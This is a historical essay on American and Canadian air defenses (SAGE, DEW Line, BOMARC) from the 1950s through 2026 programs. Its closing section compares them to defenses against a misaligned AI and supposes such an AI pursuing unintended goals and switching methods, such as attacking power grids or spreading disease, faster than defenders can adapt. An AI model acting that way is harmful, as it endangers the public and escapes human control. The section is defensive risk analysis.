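In mid-February the Air Force set up a group of about 100 specialists under Major General Howell Estes to reconsider the whole program. Estes did not ask ADC for detailed ideas because, he later told Congress, the Air Force already knew that ADC would disagree about reductions. On 24 March White and Estes presented the results at a reopened hearing. They wanted to limit BOMARC to ten sites, including the two in Canada, which reduced that year's request from $421 million to $40 million. They also wanted to cancel the hardened SAGE centers, which would save $132 million. The June 1959 plan had included both the hardened centers and more BOMARC sites.

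The hardened centers would have been 300 to 500 feet (90 to 150 m) underground. The Air Force expected them to withstand blast pressures of 100 to 200 pounds per square inch, compared with 5 for the existing buildings. They would have used transistorized computers that IBM said could process five to seven times as much data. The Air Force had counted on having many centers, so that if a bomb destroyed one, its neighbors could take over. But budget cuts had reduced their number, and the Air Force had put eight direction centers on or near SAC bomber bases and missile sites, according to Schaffel. In February 1960 a presidential committee found that a nuclear attack could still cut an underground center's communications, leaving its computer with no radar reports to process. Canceling the hardened centers therefore saved money on a doubtful improvement, but it left the network exposed to missiles.

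White called what remained "a minimum adequate defense" and said that air defense could absorb the entire national budget without stopping every bomber. NORAD and ADC disagreed with the cuts. The day before the hearing, the Air Force had asked ADC how many F-106s it would need if BOMARC were canceled, and ADC had answered one for each missile. That ratio is hard to justify, because a missile could fly only once while a fighter could rearm and fly again. White and Estes would not vouch for the ratio.

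The House again voted nothing for BOMARC and added $215 million for F-106s that the Defense Department had not requested. The missile's supporters now needed a successful test before the Senate voted. BOMARC B first flew properly on 13 April, on its eighth attempt. In early May the undersecretary of the Air Force asked whether there could be more successful firings before the end of the month, when Senate hearings were due. One followed on 17 May. The Senate restored the money for the ten sites and added $75 million for two more in the Pacific Northwest. In July negotiators from the two houses agreed to fund ten sites and to provide $100 million for fighters, which the Air Force could spend on the B-70 instead. It bought no additional F-106s with the money.

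McMullen concludes that officials in Washington did not fully understand what Sputnik meant for bomber defense until this hearing, almost two and a half years after the launch. They had been cutting the program throughout that time, but mainly because it cost too much. In March 1960 the Air Force itself proposed a smaller defense because it wanted the money for its own missiles.

### Growth and closure by year

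McMullen's yearly counts and the ADC Historical Division's figures for the DEW Line show the network growing and shrinking at the same time.

| Date | SAGE direction centers planned | SAGE direction centers open | Interceptor squadrons | BOMARC sites open in the US | Stations on the main DEW Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1957 | 36 | 0 | 69 | 0 | Nearly complete |
| End of 1957 | – | 0 | 63 | 0 | 57 |
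| End of 1958 | 29 | 2 | 58 | 0 | 57 |
| End of 1959 | – | 11 | 56 | 2 | 57 |
| End of 1960 | 22 | 16 | 41 | 4 | 57 |
| End of 1961 | 22 | 22 | 41 | 7 | 57 |
| End of 1962 | 22 | 22 | 42 | 8 | 57 |
| End of 1963 | 16 | 16 | 40 | 8 | 29 |
| End of 1964 | 12 | 16 | 39 | 6 | 29 |

The Air Force told Congress in March 1958 that it had cut the planned SAGE centers from 36 to 29. Those figures may include combat centers, while the total of 22 is for direction centers in the United States. Schaffel counts 21 direction centers. The one-squadron increase in 1962 came from a unit in Iceland that another command had transferred to ADC.

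Fighting strength fell less than the number of squadrons did, because newer, faster jets replaced older ones. About two-thirds of the squadrons flew older jets at the end of 1957, but all 41 had the newer types by the end of 1960. Even so, a smaller force could meet fewer bombers at once. The largest drop, from 56 squadrons to 41, came in 1960, before the last six SAGE centers had opened to direct the squadrons.

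### Why construction continued

The program kept moving because Congress had already voted the money for it. In 1959, the year of the Master Air Defense Plan and the cancellation of the F-108, the Air Force opened nine SAGE direction centers, 45 gap-filler radars and 15 long-range radars. It had ordered most of this equipment years earlier. By 1959, canceling a direction center would have saved the cost of finishing and running it, but not the money already spent on its building and computers.

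The Army opposed cuts to Nike, the Air Force opposed cuts to BOMARC, and ADC and NORAD opposed nearly every cut that Air Force headquarters wanted. The two houses of Congress favored different missiles, so the easiest compromise was to keep both and buy fewer of each.

The Soviets also still had bombers. General Kuter, NORAD's commander, expected them to be able to send about 200 over North America until at least 1970, probably after a missile attack. In July 1961 the Soviets showed new long-range bombers at an air show near Moscow, their first public display of such aircraft in five years. *Aviation Week* said the display proved the folly of abandoning the F-108. The columnist Stewart Alsop, who had campaigned for the original program in 1953, began warning again that the country was doing too little. President Kennedy had campaigned on spending more on defense, but most of the additional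 money in his first budget went to the Army's conventional forces.

Canada had its own reasons to finish its BOMARC sites. It had agreed in 1959 to build two, and in March 1962 the Ottawa correspondent of the *Milwaukee Journal* put Canada's spending on BOMARC sites and air base facilities at $600 million. Prime Minister John Diefenbaker would not accept the missiles' nuclear warheads without joint control, which American law did not allow. His government collapsed in February 1963, soon after the US State Department publicly accused it of going back on the agreement. His successor, Lester Pearson, had once opposed the warheads but signed a new agreement on 17 August. Four days later the US Air Force announced that it wanted to retire BOMARC A, the shorter-range version at some American sites. Both Canadian squadrons were ready by the end of the year.

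### McNamara's cuts

A year after becoming Secretary of Defense in January 1961, Robert McNamara asked Congress for $2.05 billion for continental air and missile defense, almost three-quarters of it to run existing defenses. Senator John Stennis was amazed that bomber defense still cost so much. McNamara told him that it would have cost at least $500 million more if the government had not cut BOMARC.

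In early 1963 McNamara's office ordered ADC to close six direction centers. San Francisco, Minot and Spokane had closed by 1 June, Syracuse and Grand Forks by early September, and Sault Ste. Marie by 1 October. The full network of 22 centers, completed when Sioux City opened in December 1961, had lasted less than 18 months. Syracuse, part of the first group of sectors, had operated for less than five years. That year ADC also closed 16 long-range radars and the last two Texas Towers, radar platforms off the Atlantic coast. A third tower had collapsed in a storm in January 1961.

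In July 1963, 28 DEW Line stations closed, 20 in Canada and eight in Alaska. These were the intermediate stations, whose low-altitude radar had never worked properly. In 1962 NORAD had decided that, with missiles now the main threat, it no longer needed the line to detect aircraft below 5,000 feet (1,500 m), and ADC used the change to get rid of equipment it already considered useless. ADC later calculated that it could close another 11 radar sites and still have a 50 percent chance of detecting a bomber the size of a B-47, but by April 1965 nobody had ordered it to do so.

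McNamara also refused to buy a new interceptor. ADC had been asking for one since the F-108 was canceled, because it expected development to take eight to ten years. In February 1964 the House approved $40 million to begin development. Soon afterward President Lyndon Johnson revealed a secret aircraft that could fly at 2,000 miles per hour (3,200 km/h), and McNamara said it was the interceptor ADC wanted. The Senate then removed the $40 million. The following year McNamara turned down a request for $157 million to start producing the aircraft and asked for $28 million for testing.

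### The argument that missiles would come first

McNamara explained his reasoning to Johnson in a December 1964 memorandum, which the National Security Archive has published as the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*. He wrote that the government had designed the defenses to meet hundreds of heavy bombers, a threat that "did not develop as estimated". Even an excellent defense against bombers now had limited value, because the Soviets could aim missiles at any place defended only against bombers, or use them to destroy the defenses themselves.

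He therefore recommended retiring nine squadrons of active interceptors. Nine Air National Guard squadrons would also give up their old F-89s, and nine active squadrons of F-101s would move to the Guard. This would save $300 million to $350 million over five years. NORAD's studies suggested that the changes would cause no more than 1.5 million to 5 million additional deaths in a Soviet attack in 1970. The death toll would rise from 47 percent of the population to between 48 and 50 percent.

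The memorandum's figures allow a rough check on this choice. Keeping the squadrons would have cost between $60 and $233 for each additional life saved if war came ($300 million divided by 5 million, and $350 million divided by 1.5 million). McNamara's favorite program, fallout shelters for the whole population, would have cost $5.2 billion and reduced deaths in an early attack on cities from 163 million to 120 million, or about $121 per life saved. By this measure, the squadrons he wanted to retire were not obviously a worse buy than the shelters. The two calculations assume different attacks and different supporting defenses, so they cannot show which was better. They do suggest that a weak defense could still save many people cheaply when the alternative was losing half the population.

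All the Joint Chiefs except the Army's opposed the interceptor cuts. In *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, General Earle Wheeler agreed that defense spending needed a major reorientation but wanted no significant loss of capability until the Soviet bomber threat had appreciably declined. He was willing to give up the F-89s. He also accepted the end of the Navy's radar patrols on either side of the DEW Line, although he recognized that bombers could then fly around the line and reach their targets sooner after a missile attack.

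On 18 February 1965 McNamara told the House Armed Services Committee that in any deliberate attack the Soviets would strike first with missiles and then with aircraft. The arrival of the missiles, he said, would itself signal the attack, long before the bombers could reach their targets. He therefore judged much of the surveillance, warning and control network "obsolete or of marginal value". He also said the country had more interceptors than it needed.

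McNamara was right that a bomber warning system adds little after missiles start landing. But the order of attack depended partly on the warning system. If Soviet commanders sent bombers first, the DEW Line could report them hours before they reached the United States, and the missiles would lose the advantage of surprise. The ADC Historical Division therefore argued that the line encouraged the Soviets to launch their missiles before sending their bombers. The surviving fighters would then have several hours to prepare. If the government had closed the whole line because missiles would come first, the Soviets could have timed their bombers to arrive with the missiles.

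This argument supports keeping a thin line of radars more than keeping every SAGE center. Detecting a few bombers would have been enough to reveal an attack, but shooting down the bomber force would have required the centers, fighters and communications to survive the missiles. McNamara's cuts roughly followed this distinction. The 29 DEW Line stations with search radars stayed open, but in his December 1964 budget he planned to close four more direction centers and reduce the interceptor force to about 20 squadrons by mid-1969.

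### Were the defenses obsolete on completion?

When the DEW Line opened, the Soviets were almost three years away from having operational missile launchers, so it was not yet obsolete. During that time it gave the most distant warning of bombers on the Arctic route. Its low-altitude radar was useless from the start because the design did not work. The Greenland stations are harder to justify, because they opened in August 1961, after the first missile-warning radar had begun operating on the same island.

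SAGE is harder to judge because it opened over three and a half years. Sixteen of its 22 centers were working by the end of 1960, when the Soviets had only four missile launchers. They had more launchers by the time the last center opened, but bombers still made up most of their intercontinental force, so SAGE was still useful against the larger part of it. But SAGE had also become much easier to destroy, because a missile aimed at a nearby SAC base could wreck a center before any bombers arrived.

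The government also failed to find another major use for SAGE. In 1961 the Air Force paid MITRE $6 million to study whether the network could control civilian air traffic. Officials at the Federal Aviation Administration worried about running costs, which one estimate put at $700 million a year, and did not want to inherit a system that cost more than it was worth. Their own study rejected the idea that November. SAGE's method was useful for air traffic control, but its existing centers were too expensive, so the study recommended connecting the Air Force's radars to new civilian control centers that resembled SAGE in many ways.

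BOMARC comes closest to being obsolete on completion. The first two sites were ready in late 1959, and the last of the eight American sites opened in 1962. The Air Force had retired every BOMARC A by July 1964, so the two sites built for that version and opened in 1960 used it for four years at most. But the longer-range BOMARC B remained at six American sites, and its targets still existed. The Air Force avoided a much larger loss by building eight American sites instead of 40 squadrons.

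The strongest argument that the government wasted money concerns what it bought or finished after 1959. By then the Air Force knew it could not afford the whole system, and it expected missiles to become the main threat. It still opened another 11 direction centers and six American BOMARC sites, then began closing centers in 1963. At the 1954 price of $11.8 million for each pair of computers, the six centers that closed that year held computers worth about $71 million. The Air Force had already bought many of them by 1959, so stopping then would have saved only part of that, along with several years of running costs.

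Defenders of the system can point to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Schaffel writes that the Soviet Union's roughly 200 bombers were still its largest intercontinental force. ADC quickly moved 161 interceptors from 28 squadrons to 16 other bases so that missiles would not destroy them all on the ground. None of the bases was fully ready, and several lacked supplies or proper facilities, but the move showed that much of the force could leave its home bases at short notice. If war had come that month, the United States would have needed SAGE to defend against bombers. However, the system's radars were still vulnerable to modern jamming, so it might not have stopped most of the bombers, and the crisis does not show that it deterred Soviet leaders.

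The system also protected SAC, mainly by giving it warning. Before the first missile-warning radar opened at the end of 1960, the DEW Line could have given bomber crews time to take off before Soviet bombers reached their bases. SAC's alert force then reduced its need for hours of warning. According to the Department of Defense memorandum, about 50 percent of American strategic bombers were on alert in July 1961, up from about 30 percent earlier. SAC had adopted this higher alert rate to survive missiles that might arrive with 15 minutes' warning. Crews who could take off that quickly could also escape a bomber attack. RAND had argued in 1952 for keeping more bombers on alert.

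## What stayed in use and what replaced it, 1965 to 2026

The parts of the network that survived McNamara's cuts lasted much longer than he intended. In November 1967 he approved a plan to replace them by the mid-1970s, but SAGE ran until the early 1980s and the DEW Line until 1993.

### The last years of SAGE

Harold Brown, the Secretary of the Air Force, had written the 1967 plan, which would have relied on radars that could see beyond the horizon and on AWACS, large aircraft carrying a radar and a team of controllers. According to Daniel's *No Modernization on their Radar*, a history of the effort to replace the DEW Line, the plan would have cut staff by 70 percent and costs by two-thirds. McNamara accepted the savings but canceled, reduced or delayed much of the new equipment that was supposed to make up for the cuts.

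His successors also saw bomber defense as a poor use of money. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting each side to two missile defense sites. Two years later Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told the Senate that without adequate missile defenses, a defense against bombers was "of little practical value". He had already assigned AWACS to Tactical Air Command, which would lend the aircraft for continental defense only when needed. General Seth McKee, NORAD's commander, called the air defenses a "shell" of what they had been.

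The United States and Canada kept the rest of SAGE running because they still wanted to know who was entering their airspace in peacetime. SAGE could track those aircraft with equipment they already owned, while a replacement required new money. This is probably why a computer designed in the early 1950s was still in use around 1980. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* reports that some sites stayed in service until 1982, while IBM dates the end to January 1984. By 1985, new Region Operations Control Centers had taken over the work of the direction centers.

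Admiral Radford worried in 1953 about crews watching empty skies for years. Somebody penciled "Don't you feel useless" and "I can't stand it" on the backs of the small covers that filled unused button positions on SAGE consoles.

### What SAGE contributed to computing

SAGE's influence on computers outlasted its military use. According to IBM, the project brought in 80 percent of the company's computing revenue between 1952 and 1955, and more than 7,000 employees were working on it by 1958. The market for commercial computers was tiny in the early 1950s, but the revenue from SAGE paid for IBM to learn how to build large, reliable machines.

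Several inventions that people credit to SAGE came from the research that led up to it. Forrester had magnetic core memory running in Whirlwind six months before IBM's first production contract for SAGE. An Wang at Harvard and Jan Rajchman at RCA were working on similar devices, so computers would probably have had core memory within a few years anyway. SAGE sped up its manufacture because IBM had to produce it in quantity. The Computer History Museum says this experience helped IBM with its commercial computers, and IBM names the 704 as one of them. This is the best-documented link between SAGE and later computing, because the same company used the same component in both.

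The 1950 test at Hanscom Field had also sent digital data over a telephone line and shown it on a screen. SAGE turned these experiments into a working service with 25,000 telephone lines and hundreds of people using consoles at the same time. IBM credits SAGE with the first screen terminals, which is fair only if Whirlwind counts as part of SAGE.

SAGE has a better claim to have originated the nationwide network, in which computers at more than twenty sites shared an urgent task. It also created much of the early programming profession. RAND's SAGE division eventually employed about five times as many people as there were experienced programmers in the whole industry when the work began. The division left RAND to become the System Development Corporation, with a $20 million contract, according to MITRE's *The SAGE Story*. MITRE itself began in July 1958 with Robert Everett and 485 other Lincoln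 Laboratory employees, and it still does systems engineering for American detection systems. These figures don't show what most of the people SAGE trained or employed did later.

The link to airline reservations is plausible but less well documented. IBM describes Sabre, the reservation system it built for American Airlines, as a spin-off of SAGE. In both systems, people at many terminals used telephone lines to reach a central computer that had to answer at once. The Air Force had paid for IBM to learn how to build such systems, although airlines would have wanted faster bookings even without SAGE.

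The evidence for SAGE's influence on air traffic control is the 1961 study in which the Federal Aviation Agency (renamed the Federal Aviation Administration in 1967) turned down the SAGE centers but recommended civilian ones that resembled them. IBM also lists the programming language Fortran among the products that grew out of SAGE, but that link is weak because SAGE's programmers wrote in the machine's own instruction codes.

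### Can by-products justify a defense?

SAGE benefited computing, but most of the money spent on it did not pay for those benefits. Lincoln Laboratory's budget of $20 million a year came to $160 million over eight years, or 2 percent of the system's $8 billion cost. Core memory, the telephone link and the screens were all working before the Air Force asked for money to build direction centers. The government could have had these inventions by paying for the research alone.

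Some benefits depended on building the whole system. IBM would have learned less about manufacturing from one prototype, and a single test center would not have needed a thousand programmers. Congress also probably would not have paid for the research without the fear of Soviet bombers, a fear that had saved Whirlwind from the Navy's budget cuts.

That explains why a defense project produced these advances. They lower SAGE's net cost, but they were not a reason to build the defense. Officials in 1953 were arguing about how many bombs would land on American cities, and the program has to be judged on how much they could reasonably expect it to reduce that number.

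### From the DEW Line to the North Warning System

The DEW Line did less for computing, though Waters, the Space Force historian, notes that manufacturers still make the rigid radar dome that Lincoln's engineers developed for it in 1952. The line remained in use for 36 years because one replacement plan after another failed:

| Plan | Proposed replacement | Planned date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
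| 1967 | AWACS and over-the-horizon radar | Mid-1970s | AWACS went to another command, and the radar failed its northern tests |
| 1976, Seek Frost | 13 long-range and 57 short-range ground radars | 1984 to 1987 | Canada proposed a joint study, which took over the planning |
| 1985, North Warning System | 13 long-range and 39 short-range ground radars | 1988 to 1992 | The DEW Line closed in July 1993 |

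By the 1970s the line had large gaps at low altitude. Daniel calculates that a radar 100 feet above smooth ground can see an aircraft at 500 feet from about 40 miles (64 km) away. After the intermediate stations closed in 1963, the remaining ones were about 100 miles apart. Two neighboring radars could cover 80 of those miles, leaving a gap 20 miles (32 km) wide. Hills would have made some gaps wider. By a 1975 estimate, the line had about 200 gaps below 1,000 feet.

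For a while few politicians cared, because they expected missiles to arrive before bombers. Then the Soviet Union began to equip its bombers with air-launched cruise missiles, small pilotless jets that carry a warhead and fly close to the ground. A bomber can release several of them far from the target and turn back, so the defenders may never get near it and have to find several small, low-flying missiles instead of one large aircraft. A joint American and Canadian study in 1979 identified both the new threat and the poor state of the line.

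The two governments took another six years to agree on a replacement. The Government of Canada's *Exchange of Notes Constituting an Agreement* (1985) describes the 1950s system as "in the final stages of obsolescence" and increasingly expensive to run. The replacement, the North Warning System, would stretch across northern Alaska and Canada and down the coast of Labrador. Ten of its 13 long-range radars would stand on existing DEW Line sites. The 39 short-range radars would fill the low-altitude gaps. They would need no permanent staff, so the governments could afford to place them closer together.

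Canada would operate the system. The agreement set out a general principle that the United States would provide 60 percent of the funding and Canada 40 percent, but the two countries divided the work by task. According to Daniel, the United States paid 88 percent of construction costs and 60 percent of running costs.

Daniel blames politics more than technology for the long wait. Seek Frost relied on ground radars, as the final system did, and engineers had been using electronically steered antennas since the early 1960s. But Canada changed governments four times between 1979 and 1984, and the United States changed presidents in 1981. Daniel also thinks it helped that Ronald Reagan and Brian Mulroney, who signed the deal in March 1985, were friends, while Reagan and Pierre Trudeau had not got on. The timing fits, and Mulroney later called the friendship "indispensable", though he had an obvious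 interest in saying so. Reagan was also more willing than his predecessors to spend on defense.

Replacing the DEW Line took eight years from the agreement to the closing ceremony in July 1993, while Western Electric had built the original line in two years and eight months. The Soviet Union had dissolved a year and a half before the ceremony.

### Cleaning up the stations

The crews left behind fuel-soaked soil, old landfills and scattered debris. According to a backgrounder from Canada's Department of National Defence (2009), some sites also contained solvents, antifreeze, batteries, lead, mercury and PCBs, industrial chemicals that build up in animals and people. The main concern was that these substances would enter the Arctic food chain. In the Government of Canada's video on the clean-up, *The Distant Early Warning Line* (2013), officials said the contamination was not severe and the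 risk was mainly within about 10 km of each site. If left alone, the contamination could still have harmed people and wildlife over time.

Canada had 42 of the DEW Line's sites, and its defense department was responsible for cleaning up the 21 that had stayed open the longest. It began investigating them in 1989 and started cleanup at two in 1996. Crews demolished buildings, built new landfills and shipped the worst soil and debris south for disposal. The department negotiated the cleanup standards with the Inuvialuit, whose region has six of the sites, and with the Inuit of Nunavut, which has 15. In the 1950s, planners had not consulted the Inuvialuit before building on the Yukon coast.

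The Department of National Defence (2014) announced on 7 March 2014 that its clean-up of 21 DEW Line sites was complete. The work had cost C$575 million, or about C$27 million per site, and the department planned to monitor the sites for 25 years. The other 21 sites, most of which had closed in the 1960s, belonged to a different department. Varga reported in *Military completes clean-up of 21 DEW Line stations* that crews were still working on them.

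Canadian taxpayers paid most of the bill. In October 1996 the United States offered US$100 million to settle for four former installations in Canada, with the 21 DEW Line sites together counted as one of the four, according to the diplomatic note published by the Government of Canada (1996). The offer was worth roughly C$135 million at the time, so even if all of it had gone to the DEW Line, it would have covered less than a quarter of the cost. In a broadcast transcript archived by CPEO (1997), an environmental group, an American consultant said the Canadians "got snookered". According to the transcript, Canada also had to spend the money on American military equipment.

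### Seeing beyond the horizon

Russia resumed long-range bomber patrols over the Arctic in 2007. Its newer cruise missiles can reach important North American targets when launched from outside the North Warning System's coverage. Daniel cites the political scientists Andrea Charron and James Fergusson, who called the system "already obsolete" in a 2022 study of NORAD. In a January commentary, Charron (2026) describes the Arctic Ocean as the main route for an attack on the United States and thinks direct conflict between the country and one of its main adversaries is becoming more likely.

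More stations along the coast would not solve the problem, because they still could not detect aircraft beyond their horizon. Canada is therefore returning to over-the-horizon radar, the idea that failed in the 1970s. This kind of radar sends shortwave radio signals up to the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, which bends them back to Earth far away. Aircraft there reflect a little of the signal, and the echo returns by the same route. Because the signal comes down from above, aircraft cannot avoid it by flying low.

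If the ionosphere acts like a mirror at height h, and R is the Earth's radius, the longest distance a signal can cover in one bounce is:

d = 2R × arccos(R / (R + h))

An over-the-horizon radar that reflects its signal once off the ionosphere, at a height of 300 km, can reach about 3,800 km. Such a radar near the 45th parallel could therefore watch the coast where the DEW Line stood, about 2,700 km to the north. A DEW Line radar could detect a bomber flying at 150 m from roughly 70 km.

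The method has drawbacks. Signals sent up steeply pass through the ionosphere into space, so the radar cannot detect anything close to it. The ionosphere also changes with the hour, the season and the activity of the Sun, so operators have to keep adjusting the frequency. The radar gives only rough positions because shortwave signals have long wavelengths. With a wavelength of 20 m and a receiving antenna 3 km long, the beam is about 13 km wide 2,000 km away. This is accurate enough for a warning, but a fighter pilot would need another radar to find the target.

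The northern lights caused the failure in the 1970s. The radar detects aircraft by the frequency shift their motion causes, as the FPS-23 did, but the moving, charged gas of an aurora also returns shifted echoes. This clutter hid the targets in a two-year test at Cambridge Bay that began in December 1972. Engineers could steer those early beams only left and right. Daniel explains that Canadian defense scientists have since designed an antenna that also steers the beam up and down, so that it bounces off the ionosphere before reaching the aurora.

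On 22 June 2026 Canada signed an agreement to buy its Arctic over-the-horizon radar from Australia. The Department of National Defence's *Canada–Australia Partnership on Arctic Over-the-Horizon Radar* (2026) says the radar will detect and track airborne threats approaching through the Arctic, with an initial capability by December 2029. The government has committed more than C$6 billion, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada, Australia formalize deal for Arctic over-the-horizon radar system* (2026). The department calls the technology proven, and Australia has used it for decades, but Australia's radars look toward the tropics, where there is no aurora. Canada still has to show that its radar works when looking toward the aurora, the hardest direction.

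Canada also plans a new chain of stations along much of the DEW Line's old route. Under Project Crossbow, aircraft and helicopters will deliver 47 sensor stations, which look like shipping containers on metal legs. The chain will run from the Alaskan border along the Arctic coast and as far north as Alert, on Ellesmere Island. Its passive sensors pick up signals without sending out their own, which makes them harder for an attacker to locate. Duggan (2026), in *Military could begin Arctic sensor installations next summer*, reports that work could start in the summer of 2027 and that the air force expects initial operation in 2029.

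### Golden Dome

The American program is much larger and aims to shoot missiles down as well as detect them. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a defense against all kinds of missile attack, from major powers as well as smaller states. He later priced the system, called Golden Dome, at $175 billion and said he expected it to be fully operational before his term ends in January 2029, according to AP (2026).

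The plan has since narrowed. On 17 September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, said it would give priority to defending against a "coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", meaning a surprise strike on the country's leaders or an attack by a smaller state. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes this as the Pentagon's first public account of how it would carry out the 20-month-old order. Guetlein expects to finish a first stage by 2028, mostly by connecting existing equipment, and a second stage using new technologies by 2035.

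Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that a system matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that even this system would probably not stop an all-out attack.

The two estimates cover different periods and probably different systems. CBO attributes about 70 percent of the purchase cost to space-based interceptors. Without them, its estimate would still include roughly $300 billion for equipment and development, so they do not explain the whole gap. Guetlein says outside analysts do not understand his design, but his office did not brief CBO until late September, five days before a Senate hearing. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reports that Senator Angus King concluded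 at that hearing that nationwide coverage was "not in the cards" and asked who would be protected.

Twelve space interceptor contractors had passed the first ground tests by August 2026, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. The Space Force plans to spend $3.2 billion on prizes for companies that pass successive tests, and to award production contracts only if the concept looks feasible. The Air Force was less cautious with SAGE, ordering computers before the software worked.

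Funding problems may delay the program before technical ones do. Golden Dome received $24.4 billion in 2025 through reconciliation, which lets a Senate majority pass spending without the other party's support. For fiscal year 2027 the administration requested $17.5 billion, $17.1 billion of it through reconciliation, but Congress may not pass another such bill. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* that a Republican-led Senate committee cut the request in November and warned that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the program. The White House then asked for $5 billion in the next stopgap budget, saying that production could not continue without it. That request was still pending in early December, and the current stopgap expires on 11 December, according to Smith (2026) in *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in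 Next CR*.

### Do planners look back to the 1950s?

There is little evidence that the people running these programs base their plans on the 1950s. Canadian officials cite present threats and Australia's experience to justify the new radar, and Guetlein talks about integrating existing systems and developing new ones. Historians and academics more often compare the current programs with those of the 1950s. Waters presents the DEW Line as a model of fast procurement, but leaves out the low-altitude radar that the Air Force abandoned after six years.

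Charron and Fergusson describe the DEW Line and the North Warning System as "one and done", built with existing technology to last for decades. They argue that the next system should never be finished, because its operators will have to keep adapting it. Daniel agrees with this advice but disputes the history. He writes that the DEW Line stayed unchanged for 36 years because governments repeatedly decided not to pay for the improvements commanders requested, not because its designers chose to leave it that way.

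## What the case can tell us about defending against AI

Charron and Fergusson's advice never to treat a defense as finished would be harder to follow against an AI system. Air defense planners had several years between the first serious forecasts of Soviet missiles and the missiles themselves. People might have much less time to prepare for a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

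A society might spend years defending against the attacks it expects from such an AI, such as attempts to disable power grids or spread a new disease. The worry is that the AI will have other methods by the time the work is done. This could happen because AI systems have become more capable, much as missiles bypassed the bomber defenses. It could also happen without any new capability if the AI picks a method the defenders neglected, as bomber crews could in the 1950s by flying low or jamming radars.

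A limited web search found no comparison of SAGE or the DEW Line with defenses against AI, so the comparison here is a new inference from the history. Writers on AI do mention SAGE for other reasons. For example, an article in War on the Rocks describes it as an early case of people and computers working together, which influenced the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider's 1960 paper on "man-computer symbiosis".

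The closest argument comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) write that defense planning has relied on keeping "two separate clocks" synchronized: the pace at which a country builds its defenses and the pace at which science gives adversaries new options. They expect AI to end that synchronization. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should end in 2031, and even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade.

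### A timing model

A simple formula captures the problem:

useful service = time until the threat changes − lead time

Both times start when someone decides to build the defense. If the result is negative, the defense arrives after the threat has changed.

The DEW Line took about 2.7 years to build. SAGE took 4.7 years from the decision of October 1953 to its first direction center and 8.2 years to its last. (The Computer History Museum dates full operation to 1963, which would make it about ten.) The other number depends on what counts as a change in the threat. This table gives the useful service in years for three possible dates:

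| Defense | First ICBM flight, August 1957 | First operational ICBM launchers, mid-1960 | ICBM launchers outnumber heavy bombers, end of 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEW Line | About 0 | 2.9 | 7.4 |
| SAGE, first center | −0.8 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| SAGE, all 22 centers | −4.3 | −1.5 | 3.0 |

The whole program was late if measured against the first missile flight, but every part of it had years of use before the end of 1964. The middle column is the fairest single measure because missiles still being tested were not yet a threat, though bombers remained dangerous after 1960 and the defenses lost their value gradually.

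Now suppose that an AI's methods of attack change every 24 months, every 6 months or every month, and that each change makes the previous defense useless. The useful service, in months, would be:

| Lead time | Change every 24 months | Change every 6 months | Change every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 months (all of SAGE) | −74 | −92 | −97 |
| 57 months (first SAGE center) | −33 | −51 | −56 |
| 32 months (DEW Line) | −8 | −26 | −31 |
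| 3 months | 21 | 3 | −2 |
| 3 days | 24 | 6 | 0.9 |

None of the 1950s systems would have been ready in time, even if the method of attack had changed only every 24 months. Defenders who need three months to respond, and who start again each time the method changes, would be protected for 21 of those 24 months. If the method changed every six months, they would be protected half the time, and if it changed monthly, they would never be protected.

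An old defense can still be useful after attackers change their methods. Attackers usually start with the method that suits them best, so a defense that forces them to give it up may leave them with a slower or less reliable one. They can also return to the first method if the defenders stop maintaining the defense against it. The Soviets kept their bombers after they had missiles, which is why the United States and Canada kept some radars.

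Defenders can do better by building faster, starting before a new method of attack appears, or slowing the arrival of new methods. They can also choose defenses that keep working when the method changes.

### Defenses against one method and against many

Most policies for AI risk aim at the AI itself, through safer training or limits on who can use it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that this approach will become harder as more people can afford to build powerful systems. They want governments and companies to invest in adaptation as well, which means reducing the harm a given AI capability does once it has spread.

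The paper divides adaptation into avoidance, defense and remedy. For a terrorist cyberattack on a power grid, avoidance could mean international agreements to find and prosecute attackers, defense could mean using AI to find and repair weaknesses in the grid's software, and remedy could mean backup power for hospitals and rehearsed plans for restarting the grid. The paper defines resilience as a society's capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses and checking whether they work. It warns that AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them.

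For the timing problem, the number of attack methods each measure works against matters more. Repairing one software flaw stops attacks that use that flaw, while a hospital's generator keeps the lights on whichever flaw the attackers used, and also after a storm. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) similarly distinguish "threat-based" planning, which starts from attackers' known techniques, from "functional" planning, which starts from jobs an organization must always be able to do. They think the functional approach also protects against unknown threats, even as technology changes. But planners who use it find it hard to set priorities or to tell which threats they have covered.

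In the 1950s, BOMARC could only destroy aircraft, while keeping SAC's bombers on alert protected them from both aircraft and missiles. The alert force cost money every year, but the Air Force did not have to replace it when the threat changed.

Detection can be limited to one kind of attack. The DEW Line could detect only aircraft, so the Air Force had to build BMEWS to detect missiles. A detector is more general if it looks for the harm itself rather than for one method of causing it. Laboratories that sequence all the genetic material in a city's wastewater, for instance, can notice an unfamiliar virus without knowing who made it or how. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes listing signs that people are losing control of an AI system and watching for them, as intelligence agencies do with signs that an attack may be coming. Such a list can cover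 many methods, though analysts still have to guess what the signs would be.

Backups and recovery plans help only if people survive the attack with enough control to use them. A hospital can restore its records from an offline copy, but no backup can reverse a pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI.

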